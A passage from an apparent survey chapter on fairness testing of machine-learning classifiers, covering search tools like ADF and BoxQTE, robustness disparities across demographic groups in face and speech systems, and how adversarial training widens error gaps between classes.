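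### Borrowing the gradient

In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, an extended version of a 2020 paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) used gradients to test neural classifiers for fairness, a technique taken from adversarial attacks. Their tool, the Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), includes a global phase.

1. Take a real record and try every other value of the protected attributes. If the decision changes, the record is discriminatory and the search stops.
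2. Otherwise, among the versions of the record with different protected values, pick the one whose output differs most from the original's.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for the original and for this second version.
4. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign, move that ordinary attribute by one unit in the direction of the sign. Make the same change to both versions, so that they still differ only in protected attributes.
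5. Bring any invalid value back into its permitted range and return to step 1, up to ten times.

ADF attacks two inputs at once, because an attack that pushes one input over the boundary might push its counterpart over too, leaving no difference in the decisions. Step 2 makes this less likely by starting with the counterpart whose output differs most. On models that detect toxic comments, Zhang and colleagues found about 22% more discriminatory texts this way than with a standard attack on one text at a time.

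In the local phase, ADF uses the gradient to favour changing the attributes that influence the output least, so that the pair remains discriminatory. Suppose the lender's score also includes $0.01z$ for a minor attribute $z$. At $x = -0.2$, the two decisions differ for every whole number $z$ from −20 to 19, so varying $z$ turns one discriminatory pair into 40.

ADF and Aequitas both got up to a million tries on the same neural networks. Aequitas's two phases and ADF's two phases produced these counts of distinct inputs:

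| Data and protected attribute | Aequitas: discriminatory / generated | ADF: discriminatory / generated |
|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 2,930 / 32,148 (9%) | 47,644 / 259,227 (18%) |
| Bank marketing, age | 8,949 / 32,870 (27%) | 364,758 / 700,285 (52%) |
| German credit, age | 38,479 / 99,560 (39%) | 233,664 / 398,209 (59%) |

Across the six combinations that Zhang and colleagues tried, ADF had an average success rate of 40.9%, compared with 18.2% for Aequitas. The counts of discriminatory inputs differ partly because Aequitas often generated the same input repeatedly. SG and ADF had similar success rates, 41.5% and 42.8%, but SG was slower, and ADF found 6.5 times as many discriminatory inputs in 500 seconds. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass through the network, whereas SG has to build a tree and solve a set of constraints.

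ADF is faster than Themis and Aequitas, but it needs access to the model's internals. The other two need only the model's outputs, which are usually all an outside auditor can get.

### Later tools

Later work has mostly improved individual stages of the same procedure. EIDIG (2021) follows ADF but reuses information from earlier gradients so that it computes fewer of them, according to *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022).

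Ma and colleagues improved the starting points for the search. They train a second copy of the model on data with altered protected attributes, for example by swapping men and women. The search starts from records on which the two models disagree, because these are likely to be discriminatory. They group these records by which attributes most influenced the predictions and draw from each group, to avoid starting from many near-copies. With these starting points, four existing tools, including Aequitas and ADF, found an average of 3,038 discriminatory inputs, up from 1,803.

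*Latent Imitator* (2023) addresses the quality of the inputs by searching in a latent space, a compressed set of coordinates from which a generative model can produce records resembling real ones. Using only the tested model's answers, the tool estimates where that model's decision boundary lies in the latent space and looks for pairs of records near it.

These tools may be hard to use outside the laboratory. In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) tried 41 fairness-testing tools and kept the five they could install and operate within two hours. Themis, Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG were not among them.

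### Proving that no pair exists

A search can miss discriminatory inputs even when they exist. If 0.04% of a model's inputs are discriminatory, 1,000 random draws will miss all of them about two-thirds of the time. Verifiers try to determine whether any exist by analyzing whole regions of inputs at once. According to *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (2023), this takes more computing resources and scales less well than searching. Soremekun and colleagues list verification among the neglected areas of fairness research.

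Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, made it practical to measure the share of discriminatory inputs for some models that people use on tabular data. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree checks conditions such as whether income is below 300, so together the trees divide the input space into boxes within which every input gets the same answer. Their tool, BoxQTE, uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold, to find pairs of boxes with opposite answers where changing only the protected attribute could move an input from one box to the other. BoxQTE then adds up the affected regions to get the exact share of inputs that are discriminatory. If it runs out of time, it gives lower and upper limits on that share.

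On five standard datasets, with 50 trees of up to three levels each, BoxQTE finished every test of this kind in under four minutes. For the model trained on census income data, it proved in less than a tenth of a second that neither changing race nor changing gender ever alters a decision. That speed would make sense if the trees never used race or gender.

Verifiers for neural networks, such as DeepGemini and FairQuant, split the input space into regions. They mark a region as fair if it contains no discriminatory pair, and otherwise divide it and try again. Zhao and colleagues adapted this method to trees and ran three versions of it on 25 tasks with a ten-minute limit. These finished between five and nine tasks, while BoxQTE finished all 25. But the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble, so BoxQTE may not be able to handle models with many more or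 deeper trees.

BoxQTE can also allow small differences in ordinary attributes, which brings it closer to Dwork and colleagues' original idea. But if the lender ignored sex and approved anyone with $x \ge 0$, applicants at −0.05 and 0.05 would still get different answers, which would be unfair under a tolerance of 0.1. Every model with a decision boundary on a continuous attribute has this problem. Zhao and colleagues therefore follow earlier work and count a violation only when the model's confidence in its decision exceeds a set threshold. If the tester leaves out the protected attributes, the same formula tests robustness over the whole input space, so a single solver can check both properties. A model that passes is certified only for its confident decisions.

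### Records that describe nobody

The searches generate records by changing numbers, and the results can be odd. In one of Zhang and colleagues' worked examples for ADF, a record had the code 100 for native country, meaning unknown. The gradient pointed to a lower number and the nearest valid code was 39, so the search assigned the person the last country on the list. For text, ADF replaces words with others that appear in similar contexts. Its ten candidates to replace "Jews" in a comment included "Christians", "Germans" and "Nazis", and a toxicity detector might reasonably rate the resulting comments differently.

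Dwork and colleagues defined their condition over real individuals, not every possible combination of attribute values, so different answers for a pair of impossible records don't violate individual fairness as they stated it. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that changing one attribute while leaving related ones alone can create unrepresentative inputs, but they also argue that restricting tests to realistic inputs can hide discrimination. Both points seem right. If an impossible record gets a different answer when its recorded sex changes, the model is using sex, which is worth knowing. To find evidence that anyone has been or will be treated unfairly, though, a tester needs records like those the model will receive.

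### Proxies

A model that never sees sex can still discriminate through a proxy, another attribute that carries much the same information. Suppose the lender drops $s$ and uses $x + 0.4z$, where $z$ is 1 for members of a certain club. Suppose also that 90% of men and 10% of women belong to the club. Flipping the recorded sex changes nothing, so Themis reports 0% and BoxQTE would prove that no pair exists. Yet among applicants with $x = -0.2$, the lender approves 90% of the men and 10% of the women.

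Udeshi and colleagues give the example of a city where ethnic groups are concentrated in certain areas, so a lender's model could infer ethnicity from the address. This is a serious limitation because removing the protected attribute is the first thing many developers would do.

One answer is to change the proxies along with the attribute. Chen and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness, which requires the same decision for a person's actual record and for the record they would have had if they had belonged to another group. In the example, some men would lose their club membership when the tester changed their sex. But the tester then needs to know which attributes sex influences and by how much, and people can disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about Dwork and colleagues' distance. It seems more practical to run the simple test and also compare approval rates between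 groups, because the club's effect would show up in those rates.

Tests of a single attribute can also miss discrimination against combinations of attributes. Soremekun and colleagues found that very few methods cover combinations, but Themis does. For the decision tree that changed 11.2% of its decisions when gender changed, altering gender, race and marital status in any combination changed 77.2%. These larger scores need careful interpretation because Themis counts a record if any alternative value changes the decision. Adding attributes therefore cannot lower the score, and attributes with many values tend to score high. One ordinary model scored 98.1% on race and country together, and the census data lists about 40 countries.

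### Counts are not rates

Papers on these tools usually compare them by how many discriminatory inputs they find. That count measures how good the search is, but it is a poor measure of how much the model discriminates. Zhao and colleagues' exact results show that 0.04% of possible inputs to their credit model were discriminatory by age, while 1.46% of possible inputs to their model for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, were discriminatory by gender. Yet BoxQTE produced 999,987 discriminatory inputs for the credit model, close to its limit of a million, and only 8,118 for the COMPAS model. The credit data has 20 attributes and the COMPAS data has 6, so the credit model has far more possible inputs, and even a tiny share of them is a very large number.

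The percentages in the comparison of ADF and Aequitas have the same problem. ADF's 18% on gender is the share of discriminatory inputs among those it selected because they were likely to be discriminatory.

Themis reports a proper rate, but calculates it over imaginary applicants spread evenly across all possible values. The lender's 2% depends on the tester's decision to draw $x$ between −10 and 10. If the tester had drawn it between −100 and 100, the rate would be 0.2%. If the real applicants are spread evenly between −1 and 1, sex decides the outcome for 20% of them. Galhotra and colleagues also let a tester give Themis a set of inputs that matches the people the software will serve, and it will calculate the score for them. They didn't evaluate that option in their experiments, but it is the right starting point for a tester who wants to know how many people a model affects.

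### Retraining on what the search finds

Developers can add the discriminatory inputs to the training data and retrain the model, much as adversarial training uses attacked images. Udeshi and colleagues reported that this reduced the share of discriminatory inputs by up to 94% for certain decision trees. Zhang and colleagues reported average reductions of 57.2% on tabular data and 60.2% on text. Retraining with inputs from Ma and colleagues' better starting points left 29% fewer discriminatory inputs than the best earlier method.

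These gains are substantial, but they don't eliminate discrimination. In the lender's case, the width of the window equals the weight on sex, so a 57.2% reduction would be equivalent to cutting that weight from 0.4 to about 0.17, which would still give men an advantage. The figures also measure only the kind of discrimination the search looks for, so they don't show whether the gaps between groups have shrunk or whether the model now relies more on proxies.

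Unlike searching, retraining requires a correct answer for every example. For the man and woman at $x = -0.2$, the developer has to decide whether both should get the loan or neither should. Either decision, applied consistently, would remove the difference in treatment, but over many pairs the choice would make the lender more generous or stricter.

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun's 2020 method, SenSR (sensitive subspace robustness), builds the search into training. The developer first identifies sensitive directions, the combinations of features that reveal sex or race. In each round, an attacker alters the training examples to raise the model's loss. The attacker can move examples freely along the sensitive directions but only a limited total distance in other directions. The developer then updates the model on the altered examples, which keep their original labels, so nobody has to decide the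 correct answers for them.

SenSR is adversarial training that replaces the image norm with the kind of distance Dwork and colleagues proposed. It can also deal with some proxies, because a sensitive direction may include club membership as well as recorded sex. If the developer overlooks club membership, changing it adds to the distance, which limits the attacker, and the model can go on using it. The recorded labels can also carry past discrimination into the new model, because SenSR changes the applicants' data but not their labels.

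## Are some groups easier to attack than others?

To test for robustness disparity, a tester attacks everyone's inputs with the same perturbation budget and compares how often the attack succeeds in each group. Unlike a search for discriminatory pairs, this test does not change anyone's protected attributes.

### Comparing distances

If $d(x)$ is an input's distance from the decision boundary, the share that Nanda and colleagues compare between groups is, for a group $g$ and a distance $\tau$,

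$$I_g(\tau) = \frac{\text{members of } g \text{ classified correctly with } d(x) > \tau}{\text{all members of } g}.$$

A model has no robustness disparity if this share is about the same for every group at every $\tau$. Plotted against $\tau$, each group's share starts at the group's clean accuracy and falls towards zero.

The condition covers every distance because the group that is easier to attack can change with distance. Suppose a model classifies everyone correctly, and everyone in group A is 0.5 from the decision boundary, while half of group B is at 0.1 and the other half at 0.9. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.2 can reverse half of the decisions in group B and none in group A. If the limit is 0.6, the attacker can reverse every decision in group A but only half of those in group B.

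Nanda and colleagues score each group by the difference between the area under its curve and the area for everyone else, as a proportion of everyone else's area. The area equals the average distance from the boundary, with misclassified people counted as zero, so a score of −0.2 means that members of the group are on average 20% closer to the boundary than everyone else. In the example both areas are 0.5, so the score is 0 and doesn't show the disparity. An auditor who uses the score should therefore look at the curves as well.

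Clean accuracy also affects the result. Suppose a lender's model is right about 95 of 100 people in group A and 80 of 100 in group B, and an attacker leaves 76 and 64 of those decisions correct. There are at least three ways to compare the groups:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all members still classified correctly | 76% | 64% | B |
| Share of correct decisions that survive | 80% | 80% | Neither |
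| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | 19 | 16 | A |

Nanda and colleagues' curves give the first measure, and their experiment in reducing the disparity during training penalized a gap in the second. *FairSAM* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the third for photographs damaged by noise or weather. It takes the absolute difference between the two groups' losses in accuracy, 3 points in this example, so the result doesn't show which group lost more. It also measures each loss from clean training images to corrupted test images, so the loss includes the ordinary drop in accuracy on unseen data.

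A person in group B who wants a correct decision will care about the first measure, while a developer who wants to know whether attacks widen an existing gap needs the second. Readers can calculate all three if clean and robust accuracy are published for each group.

### Bounds from above and below

Nobody can calculate the exact distance to the boundary for a large neural network. Nanda and colleagues estimate an upper bound on it with two attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which search for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.7, the boundary is at most 0.7 away, but it could be closer because the attack may have missed a smaller change that also works.

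Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. The tester builds a second classifier that adds random noise to the input many times and averages the original classifier's outputs. This average can't change abruptly, so when one answer has a clear lead, the tester can prove, with high probability, that no change to the input within a certain radius overturns it. However, the proof applies to the smoothed classifier, and a company may be using the original.

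Bounds on individual distances do not by themselves give a bound on the gap between groups. If everyone in both groups is 0.5 from the boundary, but the attack finds changes of size 0.6 in group A and 0.9 in group B, group A will look easier to attack only because the attack works better on it. A tester could prove a gap by combining certificates with attacks. For example, if certificates show that at least 70% of group A lies beyond some distance, and attacks show that at most 50% of group B does, the gap at that distance is at least 20 points. This requires certificates and attacks on the same model, but Nanda and colleagues' certificates apply to smoothed versions of the models they attacked.

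They checked the estimates on multinomial logistic regression, a model simple enough that they could calculate exact distances to the boundary. They compared 151 groups and classes across five image datasets. Both attacks matched the exact calculation on whether a group was closer to the boundary than the rest in 125 cases (83%), and smoothing matched it in 101 (67%). Guessing would be right about half the time.

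Even the 83% is limited evidence about protected groups, because 130 of the 151 cases were object classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Deep networks also have more complicated boundaries than logistic regression, so attacks may more often miss the shortest route across them. The two attacks agreed in 94% of cases on five deep networks, but both could be missing the same shorter routes.

### Race and gender in photographs of faces

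Nanda and colleagues trained models on two face datasets, Adience and UTKFace, to predict a person's age group. They acknowledge that predicting age from a face is a flawed task and use it only to demonstrate the problem.

In logistic regression, where distances to the decision boundary can be computed exactly, people labelled Black in UTKFace were closer to the boundary than other people, while women were not. In Adience, the gap for women was minor. Nanda and colleagues then tested deep networks on UTKFace, including five standard designs pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. In all of the networks, predictions tended to be less robust for people labelled Black and more robust for people labelled Asian, but the size of the differences varied considerably between networks.

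This is good evidence that ordinary models can be less robust for some racial groups than for others, but weaker evidence about how common the disparity is, because it comes from one dataset with race labels and one questionable task.

### Face detection under natural corruption

Outside auditors usually see only a commercial system's outputs, so they often test it with random noise. This is a milder test than an adversarial attack, in which the attacker searches for the most damaging change.

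Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, tested services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google that find faces in photographs. They applied 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow and random noise, each at five levels of severity, to 66,662 images from four datasets, for a total of 5,066,312 images including the originals. They counted an error whenever a service found a different number of faces in the corrupted image than in the original.

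In the dataset with skin-type ratings, the error rate was 8.5% for people with lighter skin and 9.7% for people with darker skin. The gap was larger between dim light (12.5%) and bright light (7.8%). Error rates were higher for older people in every dataset. They were also higher for men than for women in three of the four datasets (15.4% against 13.7% in one), although earlier audits of face analysis had usually found worse results for women.

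*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, added three academic models and a stricter measure that accounts for where the system places each face. Masculine-presenting people fared worse in 19 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and feminine-presenting people in four. Darker-skinned people fared worse with all six models. The commercial services had no consistent advantage over the academic models, whose developers had not tried to make them fair.

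Both studies treat a system's output on the original photograph as correct, which can make a group that the system serves badly look robust. Suppose a detector finds 99 of 100 faces in group A and 60 of 100 in group B, and noise makes it lose nine faces from group A and six from group B. Group B would have the lower error rate, although the detector now misses 46 of group B's faces and only 10 of group A's. Errors on the original images in the 2021 study were well below 1%, so the effect should be small there, but it would matter more for a detector that often misses faces in clean photographs.

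### Two-Face

In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) audited Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++ on tasks that come after detection, such as classifying a person's gender or estimating their age to within four years. One of their datasets, CelebSET, has 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, with 20 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They altered the photographs with two filters from a free image editor, "spread", which swaps nearby pixels, and "RGB", which adds coloured grain.

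The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served of the four groups, in percentage points.

| Service and task | Original | Spread filter | RGB filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, gender | 1 | 5.5 | 1.75 |
| Face++, gender | 2.5 | 17.5 | 22.75 |
| Microsoft, gender | 1 | 6.5 | 36.25 |
| Amazon, age | 19.25 | 19.5 | 1.25 |
| Face++, age | 13.5 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| Microsoft, age | 16 | 30 | 15.75 |

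The spread filter lowered overall gender accuracy only modestly, from at least 99% on the original photographs to no lower than 92% on the altered ones. Face++ had the 92% average, which would probably not alarm a company using the service, but its accuracy gap between groups rose to 17.5 points. The worst-served group also changed, from Black women on the original photographs to Black men on the altered ones, so an auditor who tested only the originals would have missed the group that fared worst under the filter.

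A smaller gap between groups is an improvement only if accuracy has held up, and some gaps shrank because the service did badly on every group. Amazon's service found a face in only 20 of the 1,600 photographs with the RGB filter, and when accuracy is close to zero in every group, the gap must be small. The fall in the Face++ age gap from 13.5 to 2.5 points has a similar explanation, since its overall accuracy on that task was only about 28%.

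The results also varied by dataset. On FairFace, which covers seven ethnic groups, Amazon's gap in gender accuracy rose from 10 to 73.6 points under the RGB filter, and accuracy was lowest for East Asian men.

The group followed this with a dataset of 6,579 cricketers from eight countries. Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, found that Face++'s accuracy in classifying gender differed between men and women by up to 38.5 points for players from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies, and by at most 10 points for players from Australia, England, New Zealand and South Africa. On the altered photographs, accuracy was again much lower for women than for men from the first group of countries. Vendors update these services, so the figures from both audits describe the versions on sale at the time.

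### Speech, compression and medical records

Newer work has extended such tests to speech, this time with a real attack. Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, attacked Wav2Vec2-base, an openly available speech recognition model, by running 80 steps of PGD on recordings of seven English accents, with 100 clips per accent. The changes to the recordings were too faint to hear. The gap in word error rate (the number of wrong, missing or added words as a percentage of the words spoken) between the best and worst accents rose from 21.3 to 29.7 percentage points.

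Under attack, the model's error rate rose from 19.4% to 28.4% for American speakers and from 39.8% to 58.1% for Malaysian speakers. The increase was twice as large for Malaysian speakers in percentage points, but both rates rose by 46% relative to where they started. The attack therefore seems to have widened an existing gap, and the model may not be especially vulnerable on Malaysian speech.

Parekh also steered the attack along the internal directions that the model uses to tell accents apart, which widened the gap to 31.8 points. Steering along random directions gave 30.9, so the accent directions account for only about one point of the increase. The effect appeared in six of the seven accents and vanished when Parekh shuffled the accent labels, but it is small and comes from one model. Recording quality may also differ between accents.

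Speaker recognition gives a clearer case of unequal vulnerability. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) tested whether synthetic imitations of a person's voice could fool Microsoft's Azure service. Azure recognized genuine recordings of men and women with 100% accuracy, but imitations of women succeeded more often than imitations of men, at 47.3% against 7.8% in one collection of voices and 29.0% against 14.0% in another. Imitations of non-native English speakers succeeded less often than those of native speakers (7.5% against 15.0%), even though speech systems often work worst for non-native speakers. The accent comparison is uncertain because success varied a lot between individual speakers.

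Ordinary processing can widen the gaps between groups even without an attacker. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) found that shrinking a face image to about a kilobyte kept recognition errors low and barely changed which groups had the most errors, but widened the gaps between groups. The JPEG 2000 format widened these gaps sharply.

Other attacks can also affect groups unequally. In *FIDA* (2026), the attacker plants a hidden rule in a face model so that a trigger, such as glasses or a lip colour, produces a chosen answer. The attack's success differed somewhat across five racial groups. People who happen to look like the trigger might also set it off by accident, which would affect some groups more than others, but the study did not measure how often this happens. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* examined the 1% of records most exposed to membership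 inference. In one set of emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common in that 1% than in the full data, and Black patients were 31% more common. These patients face a greater privacy risk, which is separate from the risk that someone could change a diagnosis.

### A certified score for each class

*GF-Score* measures class-wise disparity without running an attack. For an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$, it calculates

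$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} p_j(x),\; 0\Big\},$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the model's score for class $j$, between 0 and 1. If a model gives a picture of a cat 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", its next-best answer, $g$ is about 0.63. If it prefers "dog", $g$ is 0. The paper presents $g(x)$ as a certified lower bound on the size of the $\ell_2$ change needed to alter the answer. A class's score is the average of $g$ over its images, and the average of the class scores, weighted by the number of images, is the model's overall score. The main measure of disparity is the highest class score minus the lowest.

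The study covered 17 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models from RobustBench. "Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four. Two of the ImageNet models had a score of 0.000 for at least one class.

Models with higher overall scores had larger gaps between classes, but relative inequality mostly fell as the overall score rose across the 17 models. The paper interprets the larger gaps as a tension between robustness and fairness, but its own figures support a different reading. Augustin2020 had the largest CIFAR-10 gap, 0.43, with scores of 0.652 on cars and 0.218 on cats. Wu2020 had the smallest, 0.11, with a highest class score of 0.158 and a lowest of 0.047. In both models, the best class scored roughly three times as high as the worst. The paper also reports a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, and by that measure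 Wu2020 is the more unequal of the two (0.194 against 0.142).

The scores also depend heavily on confidence. Augustin2020 and Wu2020 have nearly the same robust accuracy on RobustBench, 72.91% and 73.66%, but their overall scores are 0.488 and 0.105. Dividing a model's raw outputs by a constant changes $g(x)$ but not the model's decisions or its decision boundary, so $g(x)$ can't be a valid lower bound for every constant. *GF-Score* sets the constant to the value that best matches the models' ranking by clean accuracy, which doesn't make the bound valid. It seems safer to read the score as a measure of how confidently a model gets each class right. Used that way, it is a first check that takes little compute, and an auditor with group labels could apply the same formula to protected groups.

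### Data, model or measurement?

The best evidence that the data cause robustness disparities is that different models have similar weak points. Cats are hard for almost every CIFAR-10 model, probably because they resemble dogs, and Nanda and colleagues' networks were less robust on images of people labelled Black. However, most of those networks were pretrained on ImageNet. After one pass through the face data, they showed disparities while the network trained from scratch showed almost none, although its accuracy was still close to chance. The shared weak points could therefore come partly from ImageNet.

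When models are tested on the same images, differences in their results must come from the models themselves or their training. After Jaiswal and colleagues applied a newsprint-style filter to a set of high-quality portraits, the gap between groups in gender-classification accuracy was 11.5 points for Microsoft and 93.3 for Face++. Training choices, including adversarial training, can also change the gaps. Nanda and colleagues' training penalty reduced the disparity on some measures, so at least part of it is avoidable.

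Removing the information that distinguishes groups may not help. Parekh halved the accent-related part of the speech model's internal signal, but the gap on clean recordings grew slightly, from 21.3 to 21.7 points. Parekh attributes this to the model using some of the same information to tell accents apart and to recognize words. An audit of commercial voice assistants compared different voices speaking identical texts, so its results are consistent with a problem in the model. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, without any attack, correctly answered 93.8% of questions asked in a General American accent and 88.1% of those asked in a Mandarin accent.

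The choice of attack, formula and group labels may create or hide some gaps between groups. An algorithm assigned the labels in UTKFace before people checked them, and the compression study used software to estimate skin tone in one of its datasets. If the software mislabels people more often in poor lighting, a gap between skin tones could partly reflect differences in lighting. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) argues that sorting patients into a few skin-tone categories can also hide differences, because skin tone varies continuously and can vary within one image.

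An auditor can check whether the measurement caused the gap between groups before investigating other causes. This involves repeating the test with a stronger attack, comparing the groups on the share of correct decisions that survive the attack as well as on robust accuracy, and checking a sample of the group labels by hand. If the gap remains, training several models on the same data would help to show whether it depends on the particular model.

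## Does training for robustness widen the gaps between groups?

Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack on average, but some output classes gain much more than others. Nearly all the detailed evidence concerns classes such as cats and cars. There is less evidence on protected groups, and it is more mixed.

### Cats and cars

Xu and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once with PGD adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class, so no class is disadvantaged by being rare. The table gives the two classes with the highest errors after ordinary training and the two with the lowest.

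| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, ordinary training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training added 23.5 errors per 100 clean pictures of cats and removed 17.3 per 100 attacked ones. For cars, it added 4.3 and removed 65.7. At these rates, adversarial training reduces the total number of errors on cars if attackers tamper with more than about 6% of the car pictures, but it reduces the total on cats only if they tamper with more than about 58% of the cat pictures.

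Adversarial training lowered robust error for all ten classes, but by different amounts, so the gap between cats and cars grew from 0 to 48.4 points. The ordinary network had no gap because the attack worked on every picture. The change in clean error is harder to justify, because the adversarially trained network gets about a third of cat pictures wrong even without an attack.

Cats also do worse if we count only the pictures that the network classifies correctly before the attack. After adversarial training, the network still classifies about 27% of these cat pictures correctly under attack, compared with 70% of the car pictures. So the higher robust error for cats isn't just a result of their higher clean error.

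Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a larger network, with an $\ell_2$ budget, and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They also saw it with randomized smoothing, a defence that doesn't train on attacked pictures. At about the same time, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied robustness class by class in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. They warned that an average can give a false sense of security, because an attacker can target the weakest class. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), they found disparities between classes in various set-ups, and adversarial training increased them. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *FAIR-TAT*, describe the same split, in which distinctive classes become more robust while classes that are hard to recognize suffer.

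### Points or ratios

With adversarial training, the gap in clean error between cats and cars tripled, from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, but the ratio between the two error rates fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7. Critics and defenders of adversarial training could therefore each cite a measure that supports their view of its effect on fairness.

Xu and colleagues' detailed results allow the same comparison for the worst and best class in two other settings:

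| Data and network | Gap in clean error, before → after | Ratio of clean errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 9.5 → 28.7 points | 6.3 → 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN28 (larger) | 8.1 → 21.3 points | 5.3 → 5.3 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 3.4 → 13.6 points | 2.3 → 3.2 |

The gap in percentage points widened every time, while the ratio fell once, stayed level once and rose once. The fall on CIFAR-10 is probably noise. The test set has 1,000 images of each class, so a clean error of 1.8% means 18 misclassified cars, and a different sample of cars could easily have given a ratio of 4 or 10.

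Xu and colleagues ask whether the gap might widen only because adversarially trained models make more mistakes overall. In the CIFAR-10 results for the smaller network, clean error averaged over the ten classes rose from 5.8% to 16.2%, a factor of 2.8. If every class's error had grown by that factor, cats would have reached 31.7% and cars 5.1%, a gap of 26.7 points, which is most of the actual 28.7. But error grew unevenly, by a factor of 3.6 for birds and 1.8 for ships.

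Adversarial training multiplies errors, which adds the most errors where they were already common. On SVHN, it also multiplied the errors of the hardest class by more than those of the easiest. Only the second effect counts as unequal treatment if gaps are measured as ratios, but the first still matters to anyone who relies on the model to recognize a hard class such as cats. If every mistake is equally bad, the gap in percentage points is the better measure because it gives the number of extra mistakes.

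Another problem with ratios is that the answer depends on whether one compares error rates or accuracies. The network's accuracy on cats was 90% of its accuracy on cars before adversarial training and 69% afterwards. The disparity grew by that ratio, although the ratio of errors fell.

### Three thresholds

To explain why an attack during training would favour the easy classes, Xu and colleagues use a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has two equally common classes, which differ in difficulty only because one is more spread out.

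Suppose each item has a single score. In the compact class, which we can call "−", the scores follow a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1. In the spread-out class, "+", they follow a bell curve centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier answers "+" whenever the score is above a threshold $t$. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, the clean errors are

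$$\text{error}_- = 1 - \Phi(t+1), \qquad \text{error}_+ = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-1}{2}\right).$$

The most accurate threshold is where the two curves have the same height, because a slight move in either direction then lowers accuracy on one class by as much as it raises it on the other. Setting the heights equal gives $3t^2 + 10t + 3 = 8\ln 2$, so $t$ is about 0.24.

An attacker who can change each score by up to $\varepsilon = 0.25$ will raise every "−" score and lower every "+" score by the full amount, so the two curves are now centred on −0.75 and +0.75. The same calculation with the new centres gives $3t^2 + 7.5t + 1.6875 = 8\ln 2$, so the threshold with the lowest robust error is about 0.44.

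A third option is to choose the threshold that gives both classes the same clean error, which is −0.33. The table compares the three.

| Threshold | Clean error, "−" | Clean error, "+" | Average clean error | Robust error, "−" | Robust error, "+" | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (most accurate) | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% | 16.2% | 39.9% | 28.0% |
| 0.44 (most robust) | 7.5% | 38.9% | 23.2% | 11.7% | 43.8% | 27.8% |
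| −0.33 (equal clean error) | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 33.8% | 29.4% | 31.6% |

The most accurate threshold already favours the compact class, and the most robust one favours it more, widening the gap in clean error between the classes from 24.4 to 31.4 points. Average clean error barely changes, so in this case the wider gap can't be a side effect of lower overall accuracy.

At a threshold of 0.24, the attacker can push a "−" item above the threshold if its score is over −0.01, and a "+" item below it if its score is under 0.49. The compact "−" class has a larger share of its items near −0.01 than the more spread-out "+" class has near 0.49. Raising the threshold by 0.01 therefore protects about 25 in every 10,000 "−" items and exposes about 19 in every 10,000 "+" items. A training method that minimizes average robust error will keep raising the threshold until the two numbers match.

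The robust threshold lowers average robust error by only about a quarter of a point, while the spread-out class loses 3.7 points of clean accuracy. Developers who adopted it here would make the system noticeably less fair for almost no gain in security. The tradeoff could look better with a larger perturbation budget or different curves, but the example shows that a small average gain can hide a considerable shift in error from one class to another.

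At the threshold that equalizes clean errors, the compact class is now easier to attack because the threshold falls in a denser part of its distribution. Moving the threshold to −0.25 equalizes robust error at 30.9%, but clean errors are then 22.7% for "−" and 26.6% for "+". Xu and colleagues want both clean and robust errors to be equal across classes, which this classifier can't achieve with a single threshold.

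In the example, the compact class gains from robust training, but on the real images of CIFAR-10 the clean error of every class rises. To account for this, Xu and colleagues add many weak clues to their model, each of which an attacker can overwhelm within the budget. An ordinary classifier uses the weak clues along with the strong ones, while a robust classifier ignores the weak ones and loses accuracy on both classes. Xu and colleagues prove that the spread-out class loses more.

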